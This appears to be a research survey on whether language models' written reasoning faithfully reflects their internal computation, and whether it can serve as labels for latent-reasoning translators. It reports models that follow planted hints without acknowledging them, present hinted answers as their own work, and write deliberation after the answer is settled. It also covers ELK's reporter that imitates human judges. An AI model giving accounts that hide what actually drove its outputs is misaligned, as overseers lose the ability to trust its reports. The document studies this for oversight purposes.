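In Anthropic's study of addition, a model's explanation described a method that researchers could not find inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation made of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which others.

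Two pathways ran in parallel. In the less precise one, a feature for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a sum ending in 5. Together, the pathways gave 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens", which is how schools teach addition. To check that the wording of the question had not changed the method, the researchers also traced the one-word answer that came before this explanation and found the same set of features.

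The explanation is partly right, because the model did use something like a memorised table entry for 6 + 9. But Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of the carrying. They could have missed it, because their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism. The features they found do affect the model's arithmetic, though. In one test, the model had to predict the year 1995 in an academic citation from the journal's volume number. When they swapped the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

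In their account, the model learned to give explanations by simulating those in its training data, and it learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method. A label taken from such an explanation is therefore an imitation before any translator trains on it.

Suppose researchers recorded the activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and labelled each with the model's own explanation. If the model always described the school method, the two numbers would almost completely determine the label. "The sum is near 92 and ends in 5" would be a good translation of the activation but would get a high loss. As in the hint example if the admission rate were zero, the labels would never describe the parallel pathways, so not even the translator's probabilities would reveal them.

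"Carried the one" may be a good description of a different network. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small model built to add reliably, which must handle sums such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry passes through every digit. Such cases make up only 0.002% of five-digit additions, but a network that gets them right must track carries in some form. The same label could be true for one model and false for another, and the training loss would score it the same way in both.

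### The direct translator and the human simulator

The problem predates the current work on latent reasoning. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates it with a system that guards a diamond. An AI model, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine when the diamond is gone. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The researchers want to train a second component, the reporter, to use that state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", but the training answers must come from people who watch the video.

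Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's inferences into terms that people understand. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor's state and answers with what a person would believe after seeing them. When the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The human simulator is still "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because people produced the labels that way. If those people made mistakes, the human simulator would copy them and get a lower loss than the direct translator.

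A latent-to-text translator can learn either of the same two strategies, with written reasoning in place of the human judge. The direct translator corresponds to faithful translation, and the human simulator corresponds to imitation of the written reasoning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on language models, still uses both terms.

Christiano and colleagues, however, mostly set labelling errors aside. They assume that the training questions are easy enough for people to answer correctly, so both reporters have the same loss, and they ask which of the two training would produce. The hint and addition examples are worse, because errors in the labels give imitation the lower loss.

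*Eliciting latent knowledge* says in an appendix that the method in some sense requires that there be no systematic errors of this kind. If a faithful reporter needs 10,000 training examples, for instance, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000. In the hint example, 75% of the labels for the relevant cases are misleading. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless consider errors a less fundamental obstacle than the choice between two reporters with equal loss, because they see promising ways to remove or tolerate errors. One is to penalise an answer only if a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative. Others are to have an AI critic point out how the person might be wrong, and to recheck or discard the few examples with an unusual influence on the result.

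These remedies suit questions about diamonds better than questions about vectors, because a person with the right evidence can recognise that a diamond is missing, but nobody can tell from a latent state that a translation has left out a hint. A loss with weaker penalties would stop penalising the translator for mentioning the hint, since the judge could not rule it out. But it would also fail to penalise a translation that omitted the hint, or one that invented a hint the model never used.

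Even without errors, training might not find the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues consider whether it would have an advantage because it may be simpler, since it does not need a complete model of human reasoning. They object that the predictor's concepts may be so far from human ones that translating between them is more complicated than simulating a person. The direct translator may also be faster, because it can "re-use" conclusions the predictor has already reached. This is the same point as the reply that reading is easier than solving. They object that the inferences a person would make may not take enough computation for reuse to matter.

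Both advantages look weaker for current latent-to-text translators. These usually start from a language model that has learned to write solutions from large amounts of text, so the translator can imitate from the start of training but has to learn to read the vectors from scratch. Christiano and colleagues mention a related concern, that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour.

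One proposed countermeasure rewards reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the state as a random seed to select one of the answers a person might plausibly give. In the watermelon problem, a translator could use some irrelevant number in the vector to choose between the four-step and two-step solutions, so its output would depend on the state without describing it.

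### Training on cases known to be faithful

Christiano and colleagues first consider training the reporter on easy questions in the hope that it will also answer hard ones honestly. They conclude that this is not enough, because the human simulator would answer the easy questions correctly too. For translators, the same strategy means training only on examples where researchers have good reason to think that the written reasoning matches the computation. This would remove the penalty for faithful reports, but imitating the written reasoning would fit these examples equally well. The strategy's success would therefore depend on how the translator behaves on examples where the two differ.

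The most encouraging evidence comes from simpler tools. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studies models that answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". The researchers trained probes on the activations from Alice's easy questions, then applied them to Bob's hard questions. The probes still tracked the correct answers to a significant extent, although the model's output did not. Training only on easy questions made the probes only slightly worse on hard ones.

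This result is consistent with the hope and is evidence against the idea that training always produces a reporter that copies the visible output. But the comparison with translators is imperfect. These probes detect one property fixed in advance, and they had already been trained on correct labels for it. A translator has to select what to mention, and a large language model has far more capacity than a probe to simulate a written solution.

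*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with CoT Gradient, a method meant to make written reasoning more faithful, and then inserted wrong hints of a kind absent from training. The models followed the hints about as often as models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but their written reasoning continued to show the hints' influence. A measure of implicit mentions levelled off at around 0.9, whereas under ordinary training it tended to fall. If a translator's labels came from text like this, the best-fitting probability of reporting a hint would rise with the rate at which the text admits using one. The labels would be better, but training would still reward the translator for copying them.

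Faithful examples are hard to find. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that an explanation's faithfulness depends on how a particular model's decisions change when its input changes, so researchers can't reuse a fixed set of correct explanations for other models, or even for the same model later in training. The paper reports gains that carry over to new datasets, but it also finds that models after supervised training have trouble putting into words the factors they correctly identify as influential, which suggests that detecting an influence and reporting it are separate skills. Because fully faithful explanations are unavailable, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses approximate labels that are meant to be more faithful than the model's own explanations. Each label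 is built around a word that strongly influences the model's prediction, such as "hate" when the model judges the sentiment of a message.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests training a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying reliability, each marked with its evaluator's level of reliability. Researchers then ask the model for the judgement of an ideal evaluator, better than any in the training data. They could similarly train a translator on labels marked by how faithful they are, then ask it for a more faithful account than any it has seen. To mark the labels, researchers would first have to measure how far each kind of written reasoning departs from the model's computation.

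## How far written reasoning departs from the model's computation

Training a translator to copy written reasoning would do little harm if that reasoning were almost always accurate. Researchers have tested its accuracy in ordinary models by checking whether the text mentions what influenced the answer and whether the answer depended on the text. In latent reasoning models, they look for the written steps in the vectors that replaced them.

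### Influences the text leaves out

The usual test measures hint verbalization. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, a second language model judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models followed such hints without mentioning them.

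Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test, with six kinds of hint, to models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate a good label. Even when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

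Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases that the judge, a Claude model, could assess. It found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied little with model size but greatly with the kind of hint.

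| Source of the hinted answer | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the result also depended on how the reasoning was judged. The Claude judge checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint and found that it did in 53.9% of cases, while a second classifier, which accepted any matching phrase,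 gave 97.3%. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own work. A translator trained on their text would learn to do the same.

Labels get worse if researchers take them from the explanation a model gives its user. Young searched for hint-related keywords and found them in the private reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final response in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword matching is crude, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from the method alone.

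The previous section's argument implies that an ideal translator would reproduce these rates. If it always produced the likelier wording, it would report the grader hint but omit the supposed earlier answer, and instead give the label's subject-matter argument for a wrong option.

Keeping only reasoning that ends in a correct answer might make the omissions worse. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A filter for correct answers would tend to discard reasoning from puzzles with harmful hints and keep reasoning from puzzles with helpful ones.

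These figures count only cases in which a planted hint changed the answer, so they don't measure how often written reasoning misleads overall. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found misleading reasoning, though rarely, in naturally worded factual comparisons and maths problems with no planted cues. Most labels drawn from everyday text may therefore be sound, but people want a translator mainly for the cases where the written reasoning misleads.

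### Whether an omission makes the text unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the hint test because an explanation has to compress a computation spread over thousands of numbers into a few sentences, so it will always leave something out. In the paper's own experiments, the hint test marked at least 80% of the relevant explanations from three small models as unfaithful, but many of the same explanations passed other tests.

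When one test replaced the whole explanation with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in the most favourable one. Another test made the model unlearn one written step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations that the test could assess contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. A third traced how a hint affected the answer and found that part of the effect passed through explanations that never mentioned the hint.

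A biased argument would produce that last result. The hint leads the model to write down facts that favour option B, and those facts lead it to choose B. The written argument is part of the computation that produces the answer, but it leaves out why the model picked those facts.

This objection is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning as decoration. It helps less with training a translator, because a label that omits the hint still omits it whether we call the label unfaithful or merely incomplete. The objection does support a more limited use of the text, since the steps in a label may be genuine even when it leaves out some of the causes.

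### Answers settled before the text ends

A model can also reach its final answer early and keep writing as if the question were still open. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cuts off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and estimates the final answer in three ways. A probe predicts it from the activations up to that point, the model itself answers immediately, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the text so far and judges whether it has committed to an option.

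On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader of the text became accurate only later. Boppana and colleagues measure this gap as the difference between the rates at which the two kinds of estimate improve as the text goes on. A value near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the harder questions.

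A translator trained on text with this fault would learn to produce invented deliberation, because the label may be a paragraph weighing A against B when the activations already identify option C. Some signs of doubt are better founded, since passages where the model backtracked or had a sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the probe's confidence also shifted a lot, though not reliably at the same moment.

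Better labels might not be enough to fix this, because a translator that receives only one activation may have no access to the answer the model has settled on. Simple probes that read a single token's activation predicted the final answer little better than chance, and only probes that pooled many positions succeeded.

In mathematics, too, difficulty makes the difference. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in 11 languages. They kept a fraction r of the reasoning, demanded an answer, and recorded the accuracy a(r). They also recorded g(r), the share of those correct answers that the text had already stated. Their score gives credit for correct answers that the text had not yet given away:

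score = ∫ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.53 in English on grade-school problems and 0.06 on problems from the AIME, an American math competition. It scored 0.30 on the grade-school problems in Swahili. With no reasoning text, it solved about a fifth of the grade-school problems in English, French and Chinese.

The score probably overstates how much computation the models do without writing it down. Once the text includes "3/4 × 84 = 63", the watermelon problem needs only one more subtraction, and a model that does this subtraction without writing it has still relied on the text. Liu and colleagues also found that the models had partly memorised the problems. Answers given with no written reasoning are better evidence of unwritten computation, at least where memorisation does not explain them.

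### Steps with no effect on the answer

Less is known about individual steps. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. More recently, Boppana and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe's confidence was high. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so most of the text on the easier MMLU-Redux questions came too late to affect the answer.

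The tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* can also be read as evidence that a model's answer does not always depend on its written explanation. Even in the most favourable setting, replacing the explanation with dots left 40% of the answers unchanged, although the model could have taken those answers from the hint, which was still in the prompt. The unlearning test gives little evidence about idle steps, because an explanation passes if any one of its steps matters.

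A written step can also be useful for reasons unrelated to its content. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites experiments in which models did better on certain reasoning tasks after producing meaningless tokens such as dots. The extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute. The model may sometimes use the tokens of a meaningful sentence in the same way, to compute something other than what the sentence says.

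Chain-of-thought labels don't show which steps produced the answer and which merely accompanied it. A translator trained on them would report both kinds of step the same way, and would supply a full derivation even for a problem the model had solved by recall.

### Tasks that need the text

If a model can't reach the answer without writing, at least some of the text must contribute to the answer. The small gap for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond and the low scores on the AIME are both consistent with this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* accepts the point and recommends judging faithfulness task by task. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that reasoning happens mainly in hidden states, except in systems where the answer must depend on explicit steps, for instance because those steps are passed to a symbolic solver.

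*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a model may depend on its written reasoning and still use other processes that it never writes down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found such a case in a difficult medical diagnosis task. The model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, but it almost never wrote that the patient's sex influenced its diagnoses, although the influence was strong.

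The model needed the text to reach its decision, so the omission can't be explained as a story made up afterward. A bias may involve no separate reasoning steps and only affect which symptoms the model dwells on. A translator trained on these notes might describe the diagnostic steps fairly well and never mention the patient's sex. Task difficulty therefore makes the written steps more trustworthy as labels, but it does much less to ensure that the text lists everything that influenced the decision.

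### Whether latent states hold the written steps

Latent reasoning models raise a further doubt, because these models never write the reasoning steps during the run. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for those steps in versions of Coconut and CODI built on GPT-2 Small, each with six latent thoughts.

The researchers first checked whether the models needed their latent thoughts by ending the latent phase early and comparing the answer with the one given after all six thoughts. On arithmetic from GSM8k-Aug, the models typically needed half to two thirds of their thoughts to settle on the final answer. On the logic puzzles ProsQA and PrOntoQA, they rarely needed any. Coconut still got 98% on ProsQA, compared with 76% for a model trained to answer directly, so the benefit may have come from its training rather than from the thoughts.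 This weakens the suggestion by Hao and colleagues that Coconut solves such puzzles by searching several paths at once in its latent states. Coconut might still search this way when allowed to, but it doesn't have to do so to solve the puzzles.

For the arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each thought into its ten most probable tokens, then worked backwards from the answer. If the last step was 30 + 40 = 70, the numbers 30 and 40 had to appear at earlier positions, and the numbers that produced them had to appear earlier still. Numbers given in the question counted as available. They accepted any of several valid solutions.

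| | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers: any known solution found | 93% | 71% |
| Correct answers: original reference solution found | 85% | 61% |
| Correct answers: best of five solutions to other problems found | 7% | 2% |
| Wrong answers: any known solution found | 36% | 24% |

The search rarely finds solutions to other problems, so it does not find steps everywhere. The second row matters most for labels, because a translator's training set usually contains one reference solution per problem. The search does not find that solution in the states for 15% of Coconut's correct answers and 39% of CODI's.

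Some of those misses occurred because the search failed. One problem, like the watermelon one, begins with 30% of 120, and its reference solution gives the percentage as 30/100. Coconut's first thought yielded 30 but no thought yielded 100, so the search failed even though the model had probably used the right percentage. In other cases the model seemed to merge two steps into one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

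The drop for wrong answers is harder to interpret, because the search could begin only if the correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens at the end. This was true for fewer than half of the wrong answers. Still, a reference solution is a doubtful label for a run that went wrong, because the translator would learn to describe a correct derivation that the model may never have made.

Finding a number in a model's state does not prove that the model uses it. Experiments on a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B address whether the model does. They used 20 problem templates, each with two intermediate values. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The third latent vector held the first value and the fifth held the second.

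The researchers then overwrote those vectors. Accuracy didn't change when the replacements were averaged over other problems with the same intermediate value, but it fell when the replacements had a different value. Changing the value in the fifth vector also changed some answers to what the new value implied, far more often than random vectors did. When the researchers removed the specific numbers from the model's processing of the question, accuracy fell close to zero. Restoring only the latent vectors raised it to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. The vectors hold the expected values and affect the answer, but the model also gets a good deal of information directly from the question.

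Even here, carelessly pairing equations with vectors would produce false labels. If a researcher spread the three written equations evenly over the six vectors, the third vector, which holds 8, would get the label "8 × 2 = 16". The fifth, which holds 16, would get "8 + 16 = 24", but no latent vector represented the final answer, probably because CODI's training leaves out the last written step.

### Longer chains

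The expected steps become harder to find as solutions get longer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found them in 99% of Coconut's correct answers to two-step problems, 79% with four steps and 38% with five. For CODI, the rate fell from 85% to 50% and then 20%. The five-step figures come from only 13 problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied the decline with a task whose intermediate values are known exactly. The model receives a list of numbers x(1), x(2) and so on. The first state s(1) equals x(1), and each later state is

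s(t) = s(t−1) · x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

so only the remainder after division by 50 counts. They trained a small three-layer CODI model on written solutions that list every state. With two or three updates, all the intermediate values were readable from the latent thoughts. With four or more, only the last one or two were. Giving the model up to 20 latent thoughts did not bring the earlier values back.

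Liang and Pan attribute this to some updates erasing history. If the next input is 10, states of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, because 81 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 50. The model then no longer needs to keep track of which state it had. Because states merge in this way, the answer can be predicted fairly well from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest.

With a prime modulus such as 41, no update merges two states, so the whole history continues to matter. On lists of up to 32 numbers, the latent model got 8.7% right with modulus 41 and 91.1% with modulus 48, while a model that wrote out its steps got 100% on both. With modulus 41, the latent model's intermediate values were also no longer readable. A full written solution would be a poor label for the latent states on long problems with modulus 50, because most of its steps are missing from those states, and a worse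 label with modulus 41.

The two-update problems also show why a correct reading can be unfaithful. The intermediate value was readable in all six thoughts. Liang and Pan corrupted the second input and then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring the first thought recovered around 80% of the answers, restoring the second recovered around 70% in the earlier layers, and restoring any of the later thoughts recovered none. A translator that read the value from the sixth thought would correctly report what the vector contains, but that copy had no measurable effect on the answer.

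A model can compute step by step without being trained on written steps. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained only on answers, held each intermediate value in turn, though a slightly deeper one did not show this pattern. Whether a step appears in a model's internal states therefore depends on the task and the architecture as well as the training text.

### Accuracy that hides a loss of reasoning

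A model can become more accurate while relying less on the steps it learned from. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* followed this through training on ProsQA. For 405 puzzles, it changed one link in the chain of categories so that the other option became correct. A model that follows the chain should change its answer. The paper's measure is the share of originally correct answers that do:

responsiveness = P(new answer correct after the edit | old answer correct before it)

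Coconut's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% over epochs 11 to 20, when it trained first with two latent thoughts and then with three, while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. At the checkpoints with the best validation scores, responsiveness was 72.5% for a model that writes its reasoning, 16.6% for Coconut, 0.3% for a model that answers directly, and 3.8% for CODI, which had been unresponsive from the start.

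Late in training, Coconut was 97% accurate on puzzles with an edit that left the answer unchanged, but 21% accurate when the edit reversed the answer, so editing alone does not explain the errors. Its latent states had also lost most of their influence. In a Llama version of Coconut, replacing every latent state with random noise of the same magnitude changed none of the final model's answers.

On such a puzzle, a label that lists the chain of categories would give a correct solution but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. A translator could reproduce that label perfectly even if the model had used a shortcut that is missing from the written solution.

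The same decline appeared in only one of two Coconut models that the paper trained on different versions of the GSM8K arithmetic problems. Noise in the latent states mattered less and less during training for the model that had to choose between two answers. It mattered more for the model that had to produce the number itself, and the effect stayed high to the end. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two models differ in more than the answer format, but it agrees with the other evidence that the model uses its latent states in open-ended arithmetic.

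The loss occurred when training removed the written steps. Delaying the next removal by six epochs delayed the loss by the same amount. Giving each latent state a target from the step it replaced raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30% and also improved accuracy. This somewhat supports systems such as SIM-CoT that train the states to match their labels. But 30% is far below the responsiveness of the model that writes its steps, and the paper notes that a shortcut could also produce a responsive answer.

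### The "faithful snapshot" claim for looped models

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro, a family of looped models, to predict the next token after each of its four loops, not just the last. They argue that text decoded from an intermediate loop is therefore a "faithful snapshot" of what the model represents at that point. If so, researchers would have accurate labels without extra work.

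The evidence comes from a test in which a looped model judges whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. If its later loops merely justified an early decision, the answer should not change from loop to loop. But over 1,000 pairs, the second and third loops agreed on 551, and the second and fourth on 361. Probes on the state before a loop also did not reliably predict the model's answer after it. By contrast, a probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary reasoning model, predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly before the model had reasoned in text.

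This is good evidence that later loops can revise a decision, but much weaker evidence that the decoded text explains the revision. Zhu and colleagues define a faithful process as one where changing an intermediate state changes the answer accordingly, but they did not test for this, saying they could not manipulate the latent reasoning. The 36% agreement is also odd, because random answers to a yes-or-no question would agree half the time. It suggests that one loop may simply lean towards "yes" and another towards "no".

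A later study, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026), decoded every loop of eight looped models on maths problems, safety prompts and other tasks. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 76–89% of the answer tokens were already final after the first loop, so decoding all the loops would usually give the same word with growing confidence. This leaves few visible intermediate steps to read, but it doesn't contradict the Quora result, since most words in an answer are easier to settle than an ambiguous judgement.

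In Huginn, by contrast, only a third of tokens were final after the first loop, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 loops for 90% of tokens to settle. Its predictions did not change noticeably more often on harder competition problems, though one might expect them to if each change marked a step of reasoning. Olszowiec and colleagues also disturbed the looped states of all eight models with noise, and strong noise reduced Ouro's output to broken or unrelated text. Researchers can clearly intervene on these states, but noise alone can't show whether a decoded word describes the computation.

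In Ouro, each loop's state feeds the same output layer, so the decoded token shows what the model would write if it stopped there. It doesn't show how the model reached that token, just as the answer "95" doesn't reveal the parallel pathways Claude uses to add 36 and 59. So far, there is little evidence that these tokens accurately label steps of latent reasoning.

### Where written steps are a fair label

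Written steps describe latent states best in short, open-ended arithmetic problems that the model answers correctly. When these problems take two or three steps, the latent states usually contain the expected values, and in at least one CODI model those values affect the answer. The comparable case for ordinary models is a problem too hard to solve without writing. The written steps are then likely to be part of the computation, even if the text doesn't fully describe what influenced them.

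The labels are much weaker for recall questions, where the model has often reached its answer before it writes the text, and for two-option puzzles that a latent model can solve without its latent states. They are also weak for longer latent chains and for wrong answers. The written steps are a poor guide to hidden influences, such as a hint or a patient's sex, on both easy and hard tasks.

Researchers could screen out some bad pairs before training by checking whether the task requires latent thoughts, a check Dilgren and Wiegreffe recommend before studying what the thoughts do. If removing or replacing the states leaves the answer unchanged, a label that describes them as the source of the answer is probably false. The check would not catch a label that omits an influence, because the answer could still depend heavily on the states.

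A translator can often use the question alone to solve the short arithmetic problems that pass screening, so the examples with the most accurate labels are among the least useful for testing whether it has learned to read latents.

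## Tests of whether a translator reads the latent state or guesses the text

Researchers usually evaluate a translator by comparing its output with written reasoning held out of training. Zhao and colleagues did this for SELR with 5% of a dataset of image questions, using four automatic measures of overlap and a similarity rating from GPT-4o. SELR's versions of the reasoning step scored about 3.4 out of 5, against 3.2 for Heima. For LOTUS, *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* reports that the most probable token matched the reference solution 70.9% of the time. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also starts from a match with written reasoning in testing whether latent vectors carry out structured inference.

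Testing on held-out examples shows whether a translator has memorised its labels, but it does not remove the circularity, because the held-out text comes from the same source as the labels. If the labels omit a hint three times in four, the held-out text will too, and a translator that copies the omissions will score better than one that reports every hint. A useful test needs cases where reading the state and guessing the text would produce different output.

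### An invented run with a mistake in it

Suppose a latent reasoning model makes an error at the second step of the watermelon problem. It subtracts 36 from 120 and gets 88, then subtracts three quarters of 88, which is 66, and answers 22. The correct values are 36, 84, 63 and 21. The translator receives both the question and the latent states. The table shows what it would write if it relied only on the states (a reader) or only on the question (an imitator).

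| Test | Reader | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a control that sees only the question, which writes 36, 84, 63, 21 | 36, 88, 66, 22: differs from the control | 36, 84, 63, 21: same as the control |
| Swap in the states from a correct run that starts with 200 watermelons | 60, 140, 105, 35 | 36, 84, 63, 21 |
| Replace the states with zeros or noise | No sensible solution | 36, 84, 63, 21 |
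| Compare with the model's wrong answer, 22 | 36, 88, 66, 22: explains the answer | 36, 84, 63, 21: contradicts the answer |

Without the run containing the mistake, only the swap and the replacement would distinguish the reader from the imitator. A subtler imitator could also pass the swap by using the states to work out which question the model was answering, then writing the textbook solution to that question. It would produce 60, 140, 105 and 35, as the reader does, and only the run with the mistake would distinguish it from the reader.

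Researchers have tried swaps on translators of latent reasoning, and have partly tried the comparison with wrong answers. Three other tests seem so far to have been used only on translators for ordinary activations: the question-only control, inputs where the text and the computation diverge, and models built so that their hidden content is known.

### A control that sees only the question

The cleanest control, based on conditional probing, is a second translator trained in the same way on the same labels, but with zeros in place of the states. If it scores as well as the original, the original's score is not evidence that it reads the state. The original might still be reading it, since the same information can be available from both the state and the translator's other inputs. A weak control can make a translator seem to read the state when it scores higher only because of better training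 or a more suitable style of answer.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* applied a version of this control to ordinary activations. *Privileged information* here means information that can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The paper examined Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a language model with no further training, and LIT, which first fine-tunes the model to answer questions about activations. It used six sets of questions from earlier work about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. The control was the same language model without the fine-tuning, given the input text instead of the activations.

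With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the control both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, LIT averaged 61%, the control 68% and Patchscopes 27%. An answer counted only if the right word appeared within the first 20 tokens, which probably hurt the control because it hadn't been trained to be brief. Since the control still matched or beat LIT, earlier successes on these questions are weak evidence that a translator has access to privileged information.

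The researchers then tested whether text inversion could explain LIT's accuracy. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. Its accuracy again averaged 64%. Reconstructing the input and answering from that text is therefore enough to match LIT on these questions, though this doesn't prove that LIT works the same way.

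*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes text recovery an explicit step. One model recovers text from an activation, and another answers questions using only that text. A person can inspect the text, so there is less risk of mistaking it for the model's private thinking. This system would also make a good baseline, because a translator that can't beat it hasn't been shown to read anything beyond the input.

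The question-only control matters most for translators that receive the question, such as Heima's. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) explains that when a later stage of a system receives both the question and the latent state, its output can look plausible even if the state has kept only part of the problem. Inversion is still possible when the translator doesn't receive the question, as in SIM-CoT and SELR.

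### States from another problem

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) reports the most detailed swap test on latent reasoning. Its system, FLaRe, represents a whole chain of reasoning as eight vectors, which it produces by refining random noise over several steps. The translator is a decoder trained to reconstruct written equations from such vectors, and it doesn't see the question when it writes the equations.

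Each test question had a "twin" that differed in one number. For example, one question says that Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and asks how old he will be in three years. Making Ann 8 changes the answer from 21 to 19. The model was run on the twin, and its latent vectors from that run were inserted into a run on the original question. An answer of 19 then matches the inserted vectors, and an answer of 21 matches the original question.

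| 824 pairs | Answer followed the twin | Same, where the model normally solves both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97% | 100% |
| FLaRe, before its last training stage | 40% | 91% |
| FLaRe, final | 37% | 76% |
| CODI | 32% | 68% |
| Coconut | 7% | 19% |

FLaRe's low rates in the first column mostly reflect twins that the model could not solve anyway. The fall from 91% to 76% is more worrying, because the last training stage improved accuracy but also made the model rely more on the question.

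These figures describe the reasoning model. To test the decoder, Ouali and colleagues used the pairs where the changed number altered an intermediate value. The final model's decoded equations contained the twin's values in 81.5% of these pairs, its answer matched the twin's in 44.1%, and both happened in 41.8%. So when the answer matched the twin's, the equations nearly always contained the twin's values too. For CODI, whose vectors they read by converting each one into its most probable token, the tokens showed the twin's values in only about 40% of such cases.

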